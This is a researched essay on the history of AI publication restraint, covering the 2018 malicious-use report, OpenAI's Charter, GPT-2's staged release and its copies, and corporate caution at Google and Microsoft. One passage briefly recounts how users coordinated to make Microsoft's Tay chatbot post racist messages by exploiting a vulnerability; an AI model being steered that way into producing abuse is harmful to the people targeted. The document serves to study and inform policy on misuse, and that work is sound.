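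The first day began with talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics. The participants then split into groups to imagine attacks and then defences. On the second day a smaller group agreed that someone should write a research agenda, and voted on which measures looked useful and feasible. The Chatham House Rule applied, so people could repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The appendix therefore can't show who suggested withholding research or what the people from OpenAI thought of the idea.

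Two participants, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, came from OpenAI. Eight had posts at FHI, including one held jointly with DeepMind. Bostrom isn't on the list of participants, but he appears in the report's acknowledgements for comments or conversations. The security specialists included Ross Anderson, a Cambridge professor who wrote a standard textbook on security engineering, and Ben Laurie of DeepMind. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who later joined OpenAI, came from the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that shared a building with FHI.

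If Amodei or Clark learned something there about how security researchers disclose flaws, they could as easily have learned it from Anderson or Laurie as from anyone at FHI. In that case, FHI would have contributed only by hosting and by helping to choose the subject and the guests.

The host of a meeting can still matter. OpenAI's staff could easily meet a security engineer in San Francisco, where OpenAI was based, but they had far fewer chances to spend two days with several of them discussing how criminals might use AI.

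Biologists had less opportunity to pass on their practices. FHI and CSER both studied biological risk, but the only participant from an organisation devoted to it was Guy Collyer of the Organization for Global Biorisk Reduction, and none of the opening talks was about biology.

### What the 2018 report proposed

Brundage and Avin circulated a draft to the participants and other specialists, and published the report in February 2018 with 26 authors. Seven of them gave FHI as an affiliation and three gave OpenAI. The authors are listed in order of contribution, with Clark third, after Brundage and Avin, and Amodei last. Clark, who worked at OpenAI, therefore contributed more than anyone at FHI except Brundage.

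The third of the report's four main recommendations is to identify good practice in fields with more experience of dual-use dangers, such as computer security, and adopt whatever fits AI. The report gives red teaming, in which experts attack an organisation's systems to find weaknesses, as an example of a practice the workshop considered clearly valuable. It expresses much less certainty about withholding research, where its stated aim is to encourage discussion rather than propose a specific solution.

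Their precedent for delay was vulnerability disclosure. They cited biology's debate over gain-of-function research as a model of healthy discussion about how much to disclose, but didn't recommend adopting its outcome. They also drew a warning from attempts to control the export of cryptography. They thought governments might be tempted to control AI the same way, since both technologies consist of algorithms that run on ordinary computers and can protect people as well as harm them, and that this could well be a mistake.

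The most practical passage for developers may be the one that treats openness as a scale. A laboratory can describe its achievement only vaguely, publish an outline of the program, or release the source code, the trained model and a tutorial. Each step toward openness reduces the skill needed to copy the work. The passage's example of something that might be too risky to publish in full is software that imitates a particular person's voice, which a company called Lyrebird was reportedly about to offer.

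*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also made a security case for "central access licensing", its term for the kind of paid service that companies were already selling. A provider could limit how fast customers used the system, which would make mass-produced fraud harder, and could ban malicious use in its terms of service.

The report also lists drawbacks. Well-intentioned researchers would lose access to the technology too, and an attacker might reconstruct a model by sending it enough questions. Central access would also concentrate power in the companies that provided it, which some workshop participants considered the biggest threat from AI. OpenAI's founders had cited the same fear as a reason to make AI open.

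*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* anticipated that a company might misuse its proposals. It noted that AI laboratories that withheld results usually did so to protect intellectual property. It said that worries about misuse "should not be used as an excuse" to reduce openness more than necessary when the real motive was competition. It recommended that anyone who borrowed a practice such as responsible disclosure explain why in public, so that others could evaluate the reasons.

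Three OpenAI employees put their names to this warning a year before GPT-2, so they knew how a safety-based restriction would look to a sceptic. That doesn't prove OpenAI was later motivated only by safety, since a company with commercial reasons for secrecy would lose nothing by endorsing the warning.

### Two arguments for publishing less

The report draws surprisingly little on Bostrom's writing, considering how many of its authors worked at FHI. The only work it lists under his name is *Superintelligence*. Its section on openness doesn't use his paper on openness in AI, which had been available for almost two years.

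The most likely explanation is that the report is about a different danger. It covers only deliberate harm. It leaves out accidents and explicitly excludes a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing developers, the danger that worried Bostrom and Alexander. Two arguments for publishing less therefore reached OpenAI by different routes.

| | Race argument | Misuse argument |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the harm | A developer in too much of a hurry to test its system | A criminal, propagandist or hostile government |
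| How publication contributes | It shortens the careful developer's lead | It reduces the skill needed for an attack |
| When to start withholding | When AI that could escape control is close | When a model would be useful to an attacker |
| What to keep publishing | Safety methods and goals | Whatever helps defenders more than attackers |
| Main route to OpenAI | *Superintelligence*, through Alexander's essay | The 2017 workshop and 2018 report, drawing on computer security and biology |

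Nobody thought that GPT-2, a text generator, was about to escape human control, so of the two arguments, only misuse gave OpenAI a reason to withhold it. Sutskever's email is the clearest evidence that Bostrom's thinking reached OpenAI, but it is mostly about the race argument, so it can't by itself explain the 2019 decision.

It may still have made that decision easier. Once the founders had agreed that "open" didn't commit them to sharing the science, they could withhold a model without giving up a principle, and only had to decide whether it was time to do so.

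### The Charter

OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of its principles, in April 2018, two months after the report. In it, OpenAI said it was still publishing most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

The phrase "safety and security" could cover both arguments. OpenAI makes the race argument elsewhere in the Charter, an official commitment, where it worries about the late stages of AI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It quoted this passage again in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). The misuse argument is harder to identify because "security" could mean many things, including keeping OpenAI's work from foreign governments. Musk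 had warned the previous summer that China would try to obtain it.

The publishing clause also divides research roughly as Bostrom had in 2016, with less openness about science and more about safety. This is the clearest sign of his paper's influence on OpenAI's policy, because a company that only wanted to protect its products would have had little reason to promise to share more of anything.

The resemblance is far from proof. Before the paper existed, Sutskever had already accepted that OpenAI would share less of its science. A laboratory that feared accidents could also work out for itself that it would be safer if its rivals knew how to prevent them. OpenAI said people inside and outside the organisation had given feedback on the Charter, but didn't name them in the announcement.

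OpenAI also had a financial reason to want the clause. By its own account, its leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought they could raise as a non-profit. They spent part of that year negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company. An organisation that expects to need investors has good reason not to promise to give away everything it makes. The founders had considered restricting releases in emails written before they faced this problem, but the need for investors may help explain why they put the policy in writing in 2018.

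### Who moved from FHI to OpenAI

Brundage is the most important person to have moved from FHI to OpenAI, but he arrived too late to have written the Charter as an employee. He left Oxford in August 2018, four months after OpenAI published it. He may have been one of its outside advisers, but that would need evidence. By the time OpenAI hired him, it had already announced that it expected to publish less, so his arrival was partly a result of its caution. He joined before the GPT-2 announcement in February 2019, so he may have brought FHI's ideas to the decision about that model's release.

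Most of the others had weaker ties to FHI. Michael Page attended the workshop as an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism and was at OpenAI by the time the report came out. Askell had worked for the same charity. Both came from FHI's social circle and may well have picked up its ideas, but FHI didn't employ them. Jan Leike, who had the joint post at DeepMind and FHI in 2017, was a co-author of *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, but he joined OpenAI only after it had released GPT-2. Clark and Amodei had never been on FHI's staff.

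In that 2022 post, whose first listed author was Brundage, OpenAI traced its misuse research to "our early work on the malicious use of AI" in 2018. The Future of Humanity Institute had announced the same report as a product of its own Governance of AI Program. Both descriptions are fair, since people from each organisation were among the main contributors. Citing the report as evidence of FHI's influence on OpenAI therefore requires explaining why the influence didn't also run the other way.

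### OpenAI without FHI

If FHI had never existed, Altman might still have proposed a veto over dangerous releases in 2015. Musk testified that an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page had helped inspire OpenAI. He thought Page didn't care enough about AI safety, and Page called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans over AI. Musk's account of his own motives may be unreliable, but he had reasons to worry about Google that didn't depend on a book.

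Alexander's essay is harder to imagine without FHI, because so much of it comes from *Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky and others had been making similar arguments for years, so someone would probably have raised the same objection to OpenAI's plans. But the objection might have found a less receptive audience without Bostrom, who had made the subject respectable among people who ran companies. Of the ideas OpenAI used, Bostrom's version of the race argument therefore has the strongest claim to have originated at FHI, though its parts were older.

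The misuse argument depended less on FHI, which mainly passed on practices that others had developed. The report mentions that Arizona State University's Origins Project ran another exercise in early 2017 in which participants imagined attacks using AI. CSER had the staff and contacts to run its own workshop, and Clark was interested enough to become the report's third-largest contributor. Without FHI, these people might have produced something similar, though perhaps later and without such a detailed section on openness.

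Even this comparison is imperfect. Brundage was also affiliated with Arizona State. FLI, which helped fund the report, had received $10 million from Musk in 2015. Musk, an OpenAI founder, may therefore have paid for some of the research that FHI's admirers credit with influencing OpenAI.

The report was most useful to OpenAI because OpenAI staff had helped write it. By the time Brundage, Clark and Amodei had to decide what to do with GPT-2, all three worked at OpenAI and had already considered what a laboratory might withhold.

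## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but published only its smallest version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes a model trained to predict the next word in the text of eight million web pages. Given a sentence or two, it could continue in the same style for a page. It often needed several attempts to produce good text, and even on common online subjects such as Brexit, only about half of its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce abuse or spam, so it withheld the larger versions' weights, the training data and the training code.

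### Four sizes in nine months

Researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of weights, or parameters. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes and published them all over nine months. It initially miscounted the parameters of the three smaller versions, so early documents give lower figures for them.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Figure first given | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
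| 14 February | 124 million | 117 million | Enough for researchers to experiment with |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | Riskier than the first, but many others could already build its equal |
| 20 August | 774 million | 762 million | Useful applications, research with partners and minimal evidence of misuse |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | Only slightly more convincing than the last version, and still no strong evidence of misuse |

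In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months and did not announce this schedule. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, when it published the second version. By November, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) described staged release as the process OpenAI had chosen from the start, which makes the plan sound more settled than the February announcement suggests. OpenAI seems to have worked out much of the procedure as it went along, so it probably did not copy all of it from another field.

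From May, OpenAI also shared the larger versions with outside researchers, who signed a legal agreement or used the model through a secure connection. It eventually named four partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's writing, the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect it, and the University of Oregon looked for biases. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies further trained copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and found that the copies could produce propaganda for each cause.

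In the Cornell study, readers rated the credibility of the 355-million-parameter version's writing at 6.07 out of 10, the next version's at 6.72 and the full model's at 6.91. OpenAI said the small last increase made it more inclined to release the full model.

OpenAI also watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. Solaiman and colleagues report that people there had discussed misusing GPT-2 but showed little technical skill, and that the discussion had declined by mid-May. They found no clear cases of people sharing malicious code and only a few explicit plans for misuse. They also thought that press coverage of the February announcement had prompted the discussion. Bostrom's 2011 paper had called this kind of risk an attention hazard, and a developer who followed the paper closely might have withheld the model without telling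 the press why.

The monitoring was a reasonable way to detect amateurs, who tend to discuss their plans in public, but a poor way to detect governments and organised criminals. Solaiman and colleagues concede this and add that they knew of several governments that had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

Detection remained unreliable too. In November OpenAI published a detector that was about 95 per cent accurate on the full model's text. On a hypothetical website where GPT-2 writes 100 of every 10,000 posts, a detector that misjudged 5 per cent of both human and machine posts would catch 95 of the machine's posts but also flag 495 written by people. About five out of six flagged posts would therefore be human-written. OpenAI had estimated in August that a practical detector would need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate. At that accuracy, only about one in eleven flagged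 posts would be human-written.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI called the partial release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". It noted that people in biotechnology and cybersecurity had long debated how to publish work that could be misused, and it quoted the prediction in its Charter that it would publish less in future. It admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and that other researchers could reproduce the model. By withholding the larger versions, it hoped to limit how many organisations initially reproduced the model and to give the AI field time for discussion.

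OpenAI cited biotechnology and cybersecurity as fields that had held a debate, but did not say it had taken a procedure from either. The citation therefore does little to show which field influenced the company.

OpenAI hoped GPT-2 would "serve as a case study" for later decisions. It expected its safety concerns to grow over time and thought AI researchers would eventually need to decide when to publish. In November, after other developers had published larger language models, OpenAI said it was keeping to its plan in order to provide "a test case of a full staged release process". By then the schedule could do little to protect anyone from GPT-2, so finishing it made sense mainly as a demonstration.

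OpenAI's staff gave the same reason on the day of the announcement, in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that began in Oxford. In *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, Brundage refers to "our decision today", so the interview does not predate the public decision. It is still useful because the three employees had not yet spent months defending themselves. Brundage said that laboratories had withheld models before, but that OpenAI had openly given misuse as its reason and was trying to establish "an explicit norm".

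Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy work, explained the publicity by comparing GPT-2 to a lawnmower that sometimes drips oil on the grass. He said most manufacturers would not begin their press campaign with the leak, but OpenAI had done roughly that because it thought journalists wanted to write more about the risks and it hoped for a better discussion.

Shevlane later interviewed a senior OpenAI employee, whom he calls Cameron, about the period before the announcement. During 2018, staff experimented with the model and began to wonder whether they had made "deep fakes for text". People told Cameron not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron generated fake news about Brexit and about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting. His colleagues became more worried when he showed them the results.

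Cameron said that OpenAI had withheld the model partly out of concern about misuse and partly as "a symbolic thing". He thought laboratories would not be ready when it mattered unless they started changing their habits while it still seemed like a joke. In January 2019 Google researchers working on a related model had listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting applications. OpenAI's staff expected Google to say little about the dangers and wanted to raise them first.

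OpenAI's announcement had expressed the wish to prepare for later models, and Brundage had said something similar that day. Cameron therefore did not invent this motive afterwards, though people who recall a decision a year or more later may give a neater account of their motives. Cameron's memory of the midterms is also useful because it concerns what colleagues said rather than what persuaded them, and it points to a source of alarm unrelated to FHI. Another employee told Shevlane that misinformation on Facebook during the 2016 and 2018 elections had been on people's minds.

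### Authors and advisers

The February announcement has seven authors, including Brundage, Clark and Dario Amodei, who had all worked on the 2018 report on malicious use, and Ilya Sutskever, who had told OpenAI's other founders in 2016 that they would eventually share less of their science. Brundage is listed sixth on the announcement but first on the May update that defined staged release. He could have brought ideas about restraint from FHI to OpenAI, since he had worked at FHI on withholding dangerous research, joined OpenAI before the announcement and helped write the policy.

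OpenAI thanked eleven people for comments on drafts of the announcement. Two of them, Allan Dafoe and Jeffrey Ding, worked on AI governance at FHI. The others included OpenAI colleagues, two law professors and the investor Kai-Fu Lee, but no security engineer or biologist. People at FHI therefore saw the announcement before the public did, but they may not have influenced the decision, since a company usually decides what to announce before asking for comments on a draft.

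The acknowledgements in the November report include Adam Shostack, a security specialist who wrote a well-known book on anticipating how attackers will approach a system, but not Dafoe. By then OpenAI had published three of the four versions, so Shostack's advice can't explain why it withheld them. If OpenAI had taken its approach directly from security specialists, they would probably have been among its advisers in February. But acknowledgements are incomplete, and Clark and Amodei had spent two days with such specialists in Oxford in 2017.

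Clark also used Bostrom's vocabulary on the day of the announcement. He told 80,000 Hours that talking to armed forces about AI carried "a lot of information hazard", and mentioned that a researcher from FHI wrote the policy section of his newsletter, so he was in regular contact with the institute. Yet OpenAI's announcement contains neither "information hazard" nor "unilateralist's curse". OpenAI chose the language of computer security, which more of its readers would have known and respected.

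### Early reactions

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, defended the idea of a delay. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) compared the sudden release of a powerful model to a "zero-day" attack, which exploits a computer security flaw before anyone has had time to prepare. He doubted that AI researchers should accept such releases as normal. He also wrote that Brundage had been "heavily involved" in OpenAI's decision.

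Howard estimated how long the delay might last by working out what it would cost to copy the model. OpenAI had trained GPT-2's predecessor in a month on eight graphics processors. GPT-2 was about ten times larger, so Howard assumed it would need 80. Renting eight cost about $5,300 a month, so renting 80 for a month would cost about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 allowing for mistakes. He expected a copy to take at least a couple of months.

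Howard saw that such a price would keep the model from small organisations but not from a government that wanted to disrupt an election. He thought the best defence against machine-written propaganda was to let many people study and use the same tools. He could not decide whether OpenAI should have released the model.

A week after the announcement, researchers at the security company Endgame explained why they published work that criminals might use. *Why we release our security research* gives the example of a program that alters malicious software until an AI-based virus scanner no longer recognises it. Endgame had published the program alongside the best known defence. The company recommended following the usual disclosure rules, including telling the people affected early and allowing plenty of time before publication.

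The security company Endgame did not demand the release of GPT-2. Its researchers thought that openness had real scientific value and that a hostile government could rebuild the model anyway, but they did not want every unskilled attacker to have it. They also argued that people can't be patched the way software can, a point Shevlane and Dafoe later developed. They suggested that developers of dangerous models should be able to submit them for outside review, with a report on how to reduce the harm. This proposal is closer to biology's review boards than to anything in computer security.

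Many AI researchers were more critical. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) cites the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. Some researchers complained that journalists had tried GPT-2 before other scientists could. OpenAI also ended its announcement with an invitation to apply for jobs.

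Shevlane explains that even a sincere warning would have looked like boasting, because a laboratory that calls its model newly dangerous also implies that it has built something new. GPT-2 was mostly a larger version of earlier models, so researchers thought OpenAI was claiming too much credit for a small advance. One of them joked that the model must be dangerous because it scored slightly better than its predecessors on a standard test.

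Clark's lawnmower comparison shows that OpenAI did want attention. It had no GPT-2 product to sell, but it needed recruits and investors, and a famous model could attract both. A desire for publicity explains the dramatic announcement better than it explains the months of contracts, monitoring and detection research that followed.

In October 2019, the law professor Rebecca Crootof warned in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* that a company might exaggerate dangers to justify secrecy that served its own interests. She proposed that developers say what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that outsiders can criticise weak excuses. Citing Bostrom's list of kinds of openness, she noted that a developer can be open about a model's abilities while keeping its code private.

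Crootof praised OpenAI for starting this discussion, though she had commented on a draft of the February announcement and thanked Brundage and Clark for conversations that informed her article. Her remedy would have worked only imperfectly for GPT-2, because most researchers could not test OpenAI's claims about the full model until OpenAI or someone else released one like it.

### The people who copied GPT-2

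By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. It could not force any of them to keep their copies private, so the delay depended on persuading them.

In late May researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, their model for writing fake news. Although they thought secrecy mainly hurt defenders, they at first sent its largest version only to researchers who asked by email. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that he withheld it mainly because releasing it might "rub people the wrong way". The team published it in September, before OpenAI published the full GPT-2.

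Zellers and his colleagues had first sought access to GPT-2, but OpenAI's terms were too restrictive for their planned research. Vincent Racaniello had raised a similar objection to limiting access to approved readers during the H5N1 dispute. In AI, the people left out could build their own model.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced in June that he had reproduced the full model and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it and used computing time worth around $43,000, which Google gave him free. Clark and other OpenAI employees called him and described how propagandists might use the model. Leahy took the danger more seriously after the call but still intended to publish.

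Leahy changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studied how to make superintelligent AI safe. Shlegeris told him that GPT-2 would probably do little harm, but that it was more important for laboratories to feel free to take their time with more dangerous systems. Releasing the copy might damage that habit before it had formed. Leahy agreed at once and kept his copy private. The copy later proved much weaker than the original.

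The argument that persuaded him was therefore about haste in building advanced AI, the subject of Sutskever's 2016 email, and not about fake news. MIRI had been making similar arguments for years without relying on FHI. Many people who worried about superintelligence thus wanted to practise restraint on a fairly harmless model, and OpenAI could have got the idea from many of them.

In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, published a copy of the full model without telling OpenAI's policy staff. They too had used free computing from Google. Gokaslan thought a patient person could do the same for less than $10,000. In September the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model that users could steer towards a particular style, such as that of a conspiracy theory forum. Shevlane estimates that OpenAI delayed public access to a comparable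 model by four to seven months. Cameron admitted that the spread of such models had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release its own.

These events resemble the unilateralist's curse. Several groups had similar models and most held them back, but only one had to publish for everyone to have access. Solaiman and colleagues drew much the same lesson without using the phrase. They observed that the effect of one laboratory's decision often depends on what others do, and urged laboratories to communicate more. They also admitted that before the announcement OpenAI did not know whether or how soon its rivals would publish something similar. If OpenAI had set out to follow Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, it would have tried to learn its rivals' plans before the announcement.

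### How far the practice spread

Other companies also limited their releases. Hugging Face, which made conversational software, and AI21, an Israeli developer, published no models larger than those OpenAI had released. The chip maker NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published its code but not its weights. In early 2020 Google and Microsoft announced large language models without releasing them.

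Few of these companies seem to have been convinced that GPT-2 was dangerous. AI21 said the risk of fake news was overemphasised but followed OpenAI out of respect for its colleagues. A Hugging Face employee told Shevlane that releasing a larger model would have been unfair after the company had borrowed so much from OpenAI, and that they expected OpenAI to publish soon anyway. Cameron, who was not involved in NVIDIA's decision, attributed it to fear of bad publicity. OpenAI had made it embarrassing to publish such a model without comment, so companies had a reason to copy its caution even if they didn't share its worries.

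The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and research groups, tried to turn these individual choices into a shared practice. In March 2019 it held a dinner with OpenAI to discuss whether laboratories should check their research for malicious uses before publishing it. The guests disagreed, but one senior figure from a large company, who had recently designed its review process, left wanting to look into adding such a check. In June the partnership and OpenAI began a joint project on publication norms, and in 2021 the partnership published recommendations.

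Salesforce consulted the partnership's staff before deciding to publish its model. Solaiman and colleagues cite that decision as an example of a company trying out the partnership's approach. The habit of discussing risks before a release therefore spread most easily, because a company could adopt it and still publish everything while calling itself responsible.

Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone made more detailed proposals in a July 2019 working paper on "synthetic media", meaning text, sound and images that machines create or alter. They reviewed how other fields reduced the risks of research and set out several ways to release machine learning research. In their paper on openness and prudence, they divide the choice into what a developer releases, when, and to whom. OpenAI varied all three with GPT-2 by releasing smaller versions first, spacing the releases over months and giving partners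 early access.

They also asked who should make such decisions. They argued that established procedures, like those in biology and computer security, would give the public more reason to trust a decision to withhold research and make it harder for a laboratory to cite misuse as an excuse for secrecy. They suggested assessing some risks at the start of a project, as ethics boards do in medicine, but warned that this would be difficult because much AI research has no single use. OpenAI's first experiment had none of these outside checks.

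### Comparing the release with the four accounts

No field had a ready-made procedure that matches what OpenAI did.

| Feature of the release | FHI | Computer security | Dual-use biology | Corporate risk management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI decided alone | Poor fit: it should have consulted its peers | Poor fit: a finder negotiates with a vendor | Poor fit: an outside body should review the work | Good fit |
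| It announced the danger to everyone | Poor fit: this creates an attention hazard | Partial fit: the vendor should hear first | Poor fit: officials should hear first | Good fit only if it wanted publicity |
| It set no date for full release | Good fit | Poor fit | Good fit | Good fit |
| Approved partners had early access | Partial fit | Partial fit: they could prepare defences | Good fit | Partial fit |
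| It finally published the full model free | Good fit if the danger seemed small | Partial fit: no repair had come first | Poor fit | Partial fit: similar models were public, but it earned nothing |
| It wanted practice for riskier models | Good fit | Poor fit | Partial fit | Good fit only if practice brought publicity |

OpenAI's "experiment in responsible disclosure" lacked most of what makes disclosure work, including a vendor to warn and a patch to wait for. The promise to discuss the strategy after six months was a little like a disclosure deadline, but it committed OpenAI only to a discussion. When OpenAI published the full model, its own detector was not accurate enough to use alone, so there was still nothing a security researcher would recognise as a fix. The release most resembled vulnerability disclosure in that OpenAI expected defenders to use the delay and gave some of them the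 model early.

Those partnerships look more like American officials' plan to share the H5N1 details with approved scientists, which was abandoned in 2012. OpenAI succeeded on a small scale because it needed contracts with only four organisations. But it had no equivalent of the NSABB, the board that reviewed the flu papers, and it was free to ignore whatever its partners reported.

Corporate caution explains why OpenAI kept control of the decision and was more willing to publish after others had. It explains less well why a company would draw attention to its product's worst uses, unless it wanted the attention. OpenAI also did not reserve the full model for paying customers, as a company protecting a valuable asset might have.

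The best evidence for FHI's influence is that OpenAI used a model of uncertain danger to prepare for worse ones, and that Brundage, a former FHI researcher, helped design the policy. But OpenAI publicized its decision widely and did not consult its rivals, which is evidence against it applying FHI's ideas directly. It is therefore more plausible that FHI influenced OpenAI through Brundage than that OpenAI followed a plan from Oxford. However, nobody has published a memo or message from before the announcement in which Brundage persuades his colleagues, and according to Cameron, they had their own reasons to worry.

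### What became of staged release

In 2020 OpenAI offered access to its next major language model, GPT-3, through an API and kept the weights, rather than repeating the whole GPT-2 procedure. This meant it could later restrict or withdraw access, which it could not do with GPT-2 once the weights were public. Researchers could study GPT-3 without negotiating a separate partnership, but they depended on OpenAI for access. OpenAI did not publish the weights of another large language model until August 2025.

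The GPT-2 experiment ended with the weights available for anyone to download. Afterwards, some laboratories still widened access to new models gradually, but without necessarily releasing the weights.

Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that by June 2024 anyone could train a GPT-2-class model from scratch for around $20. His post links to an essay in which Clark, by then at the AI company Anthropic, looked back on the decision. Clark compared predicting AI's dangers to trading in financial markets, where people can be right about what will happen but have little chance of knowing when.

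## Corporate caution and competition, from Google's face search to GPT-4

Companies withheld working AI systems from the market years before OpenAI held back GPT-2. In 2011 Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, said the company had built software that could identify a stranger from a photograph but had withheld it. FHI had no AI governance programme at the time, and most of Schmidt's reasons were ones any large company might give. If such reasons also explain how companies later handled language models, FHI's influence explains little of that behaviour.

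### Four business motives

Ordinary business caution combines at least four motives, and each leads a company to hide something different. A company that fears for its reputation holds back whatever might embarrass it. One that fears liability holds back what might bring lawsuits or new regulation. One with trade secrets hides its methods from competitors, even when it sells the result to anyone who will pay. A company that sells access to a model has to keep the weights private, because few customers would pay for a model they could download free, but it otherwise wants as many users as possible.

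| Motive | What the company holds back | What else to expect | When the restraint should end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Anything that could cause a scandal | Famous firms are more careful than start-ups, and withdraw products quickly | When waiting costs more than a scandal would |
| Legal liability | Uses that invite lawsuits or new laws | Lawyers help to design the product | When the law is clear |
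| Trade secrets | Design, training data and methods | Secrecy even about products on open sale | When rivals have caught up |
| Paid access | The weights | Few refusals of paying customers | When nobody will pay |

A company's silence about its methods doesn't establish its motive, because it could be protecting its business or, as in Bostrom's race argument, preserving a careful laboratory's lead. But a company acting on that argument should also launch slowly and avoid publicity, even though it loses business by doing so.

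### Google's face search

Google's Goggles app could identify a building or a painting from a phone photograph. In CNN's *Google making app that would identify people's faces* (2011), Hartmut Neven, who ran Google's image recognition work, said the company could already match faces to names using pictures on public websites. Attempts to turn this into a product had often stalled because staff worried about how privacy advocates would react. Neven said an established company had to be "way more conservative than a little startup that has nothing to lose".

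Neven's remark makes sense if we compare expected gains and losses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a face-search app would earn $50 million and has a 5 per cent chance of causing a scandal. If the scandal would take 1 per cent off the value of a company worth $200 billion, the expected loss is $100 million, so the company should not release the app. A start-up worth $10 million can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is at most $500,000 and it should launch, even if it has the same scruples as the larger company.

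Google had recently faced a scandal over its social network Buzz, which had published the names of people whom Gmail users regularly emailed. Google paid $8.5 million to settle a lawsuit and agreed with the Federal Trade Commission to have its privacy procedures independently reviewed every two years. According to IT Pro's *Google keeping face recognition under wraps over privacy criticisms*, Schmidt said the company was holding back face recognition because of widespread criticism of how it had handled privacy when launching products.

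Google also worried about the law. Employees who tested the face software had to give explicit consent on record. In May 2011 Schmidt said popularising the technology might lead governments to pass broad laws with unintended consequences, according to *Schmidt* (2011), a news summary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He also said lawyers and policy specialists now worked alongside product teams, as CNN's *Google taking more cautious stance on privacy* (2011) reported.

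Schmidt and Neven also talked about misuse by strangers, the reason OpenAI later gave for withholding GPT-2. Engadget's *Live from D9* (2011), a running record of a conference on 31 May, records Schmidt's worry about combining face data with location data. "An evil dictator could use that against you," he said, and in the same sentence he went on to mention European regulation. Neven said women imagined a man photographing them in a bar and finding out where they lived. Companies therefore knew without FHI's help that strangers might abuse an AI system, and that this was a respectable reason to withhold one.

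Neither man mentioned FHI, and the dates make its influence unlikely. Search Engine Land's *With mobile face recognition Google crosses the creepy line* quotes a company statement from spring 2011 saying that for over a year Google had refused to add faces to Goggles without a strong privacy model. The refusal therefore began by early 2010, when FHI was only starting to work on AI and before Bostrom's paper on information hazards came out in 2011.

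Critics doubted that Google had given up on the technology. In *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?*, Consumer Watchdog pointed out that Google bought a face-recognition company in July, weeks after Schmidt spoke. The software may also have been too unreliable to sell easily, though its accuracy was alarming for the people it could identify. According to the Star Tribune, Schmidt later told an audience in Minnesota that it had a 50 per cent chance of identifying someone who faced the camera and had at least 13 pictures online.

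### Tay and the refusal of 2018

Microsoft learned that chatbots could damage its reputation when it released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within hours users got Tay to post racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that Peter Lee, the company's head of research, was "deeply sorry" two days after the launch. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* quotes Lee as saying that the tweets "do not represent who we are or what we stand for".

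Tay is a weak example of release restraint, since Microsoft withdrew it only after it had failed. But it shows that a large company was already describing the misuse of a language system in the vocabulary of computer security a year before FHI's workshop on malicious uses of AI. In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Lee blamed a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability. He was apologising for Tay's insults, and the apology shows no sign of influence from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published two years earlier.

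In December 2018, Google announced that its cloud business would not yet sell general-purpose face recognition. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2018) noted in its response that Google had cited the risk that the technology would be abused. Google's decision is harder to explain by commercial motives alone, because it was giving up income that Amazon was already earning by providing a similar service, Rekognition, to government agencies.

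Google would have offered the service through an API, which would have let it monitor customers and cut off abusers, but it still considered the risk too great. Eighteen months later, OpenAI presented the same kind of control as a safety advantage. The difference may lie in the customers, since a provider can easily ban a spammer but would find it awkward to enforce its rules on a police force.

Google's own staff were the most likely source of the decision. The ACLU of Northern California credited employees who had campaigned for the AI principles that Google adopted that June. PYMNTS's *Google Pauses Facial Recognition Commercialization* reports that some employees had resigned over Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and that critics had attacked plans for a censored search engine in China. The ACLU had also been campaigning and had reason to present the decision as a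 victory for activism, but the evidence of the resignations does not depend on its account.

The 2018 report on malicious use had appeared ten months earlier, so FHI could have had an influence here, whereas the timing nearly rules that out for 2011. But there is no sign that Google's protesters needed it. They objected to particular contracts with particular governments, while the report's section on openness dealt with what researchers should publish.

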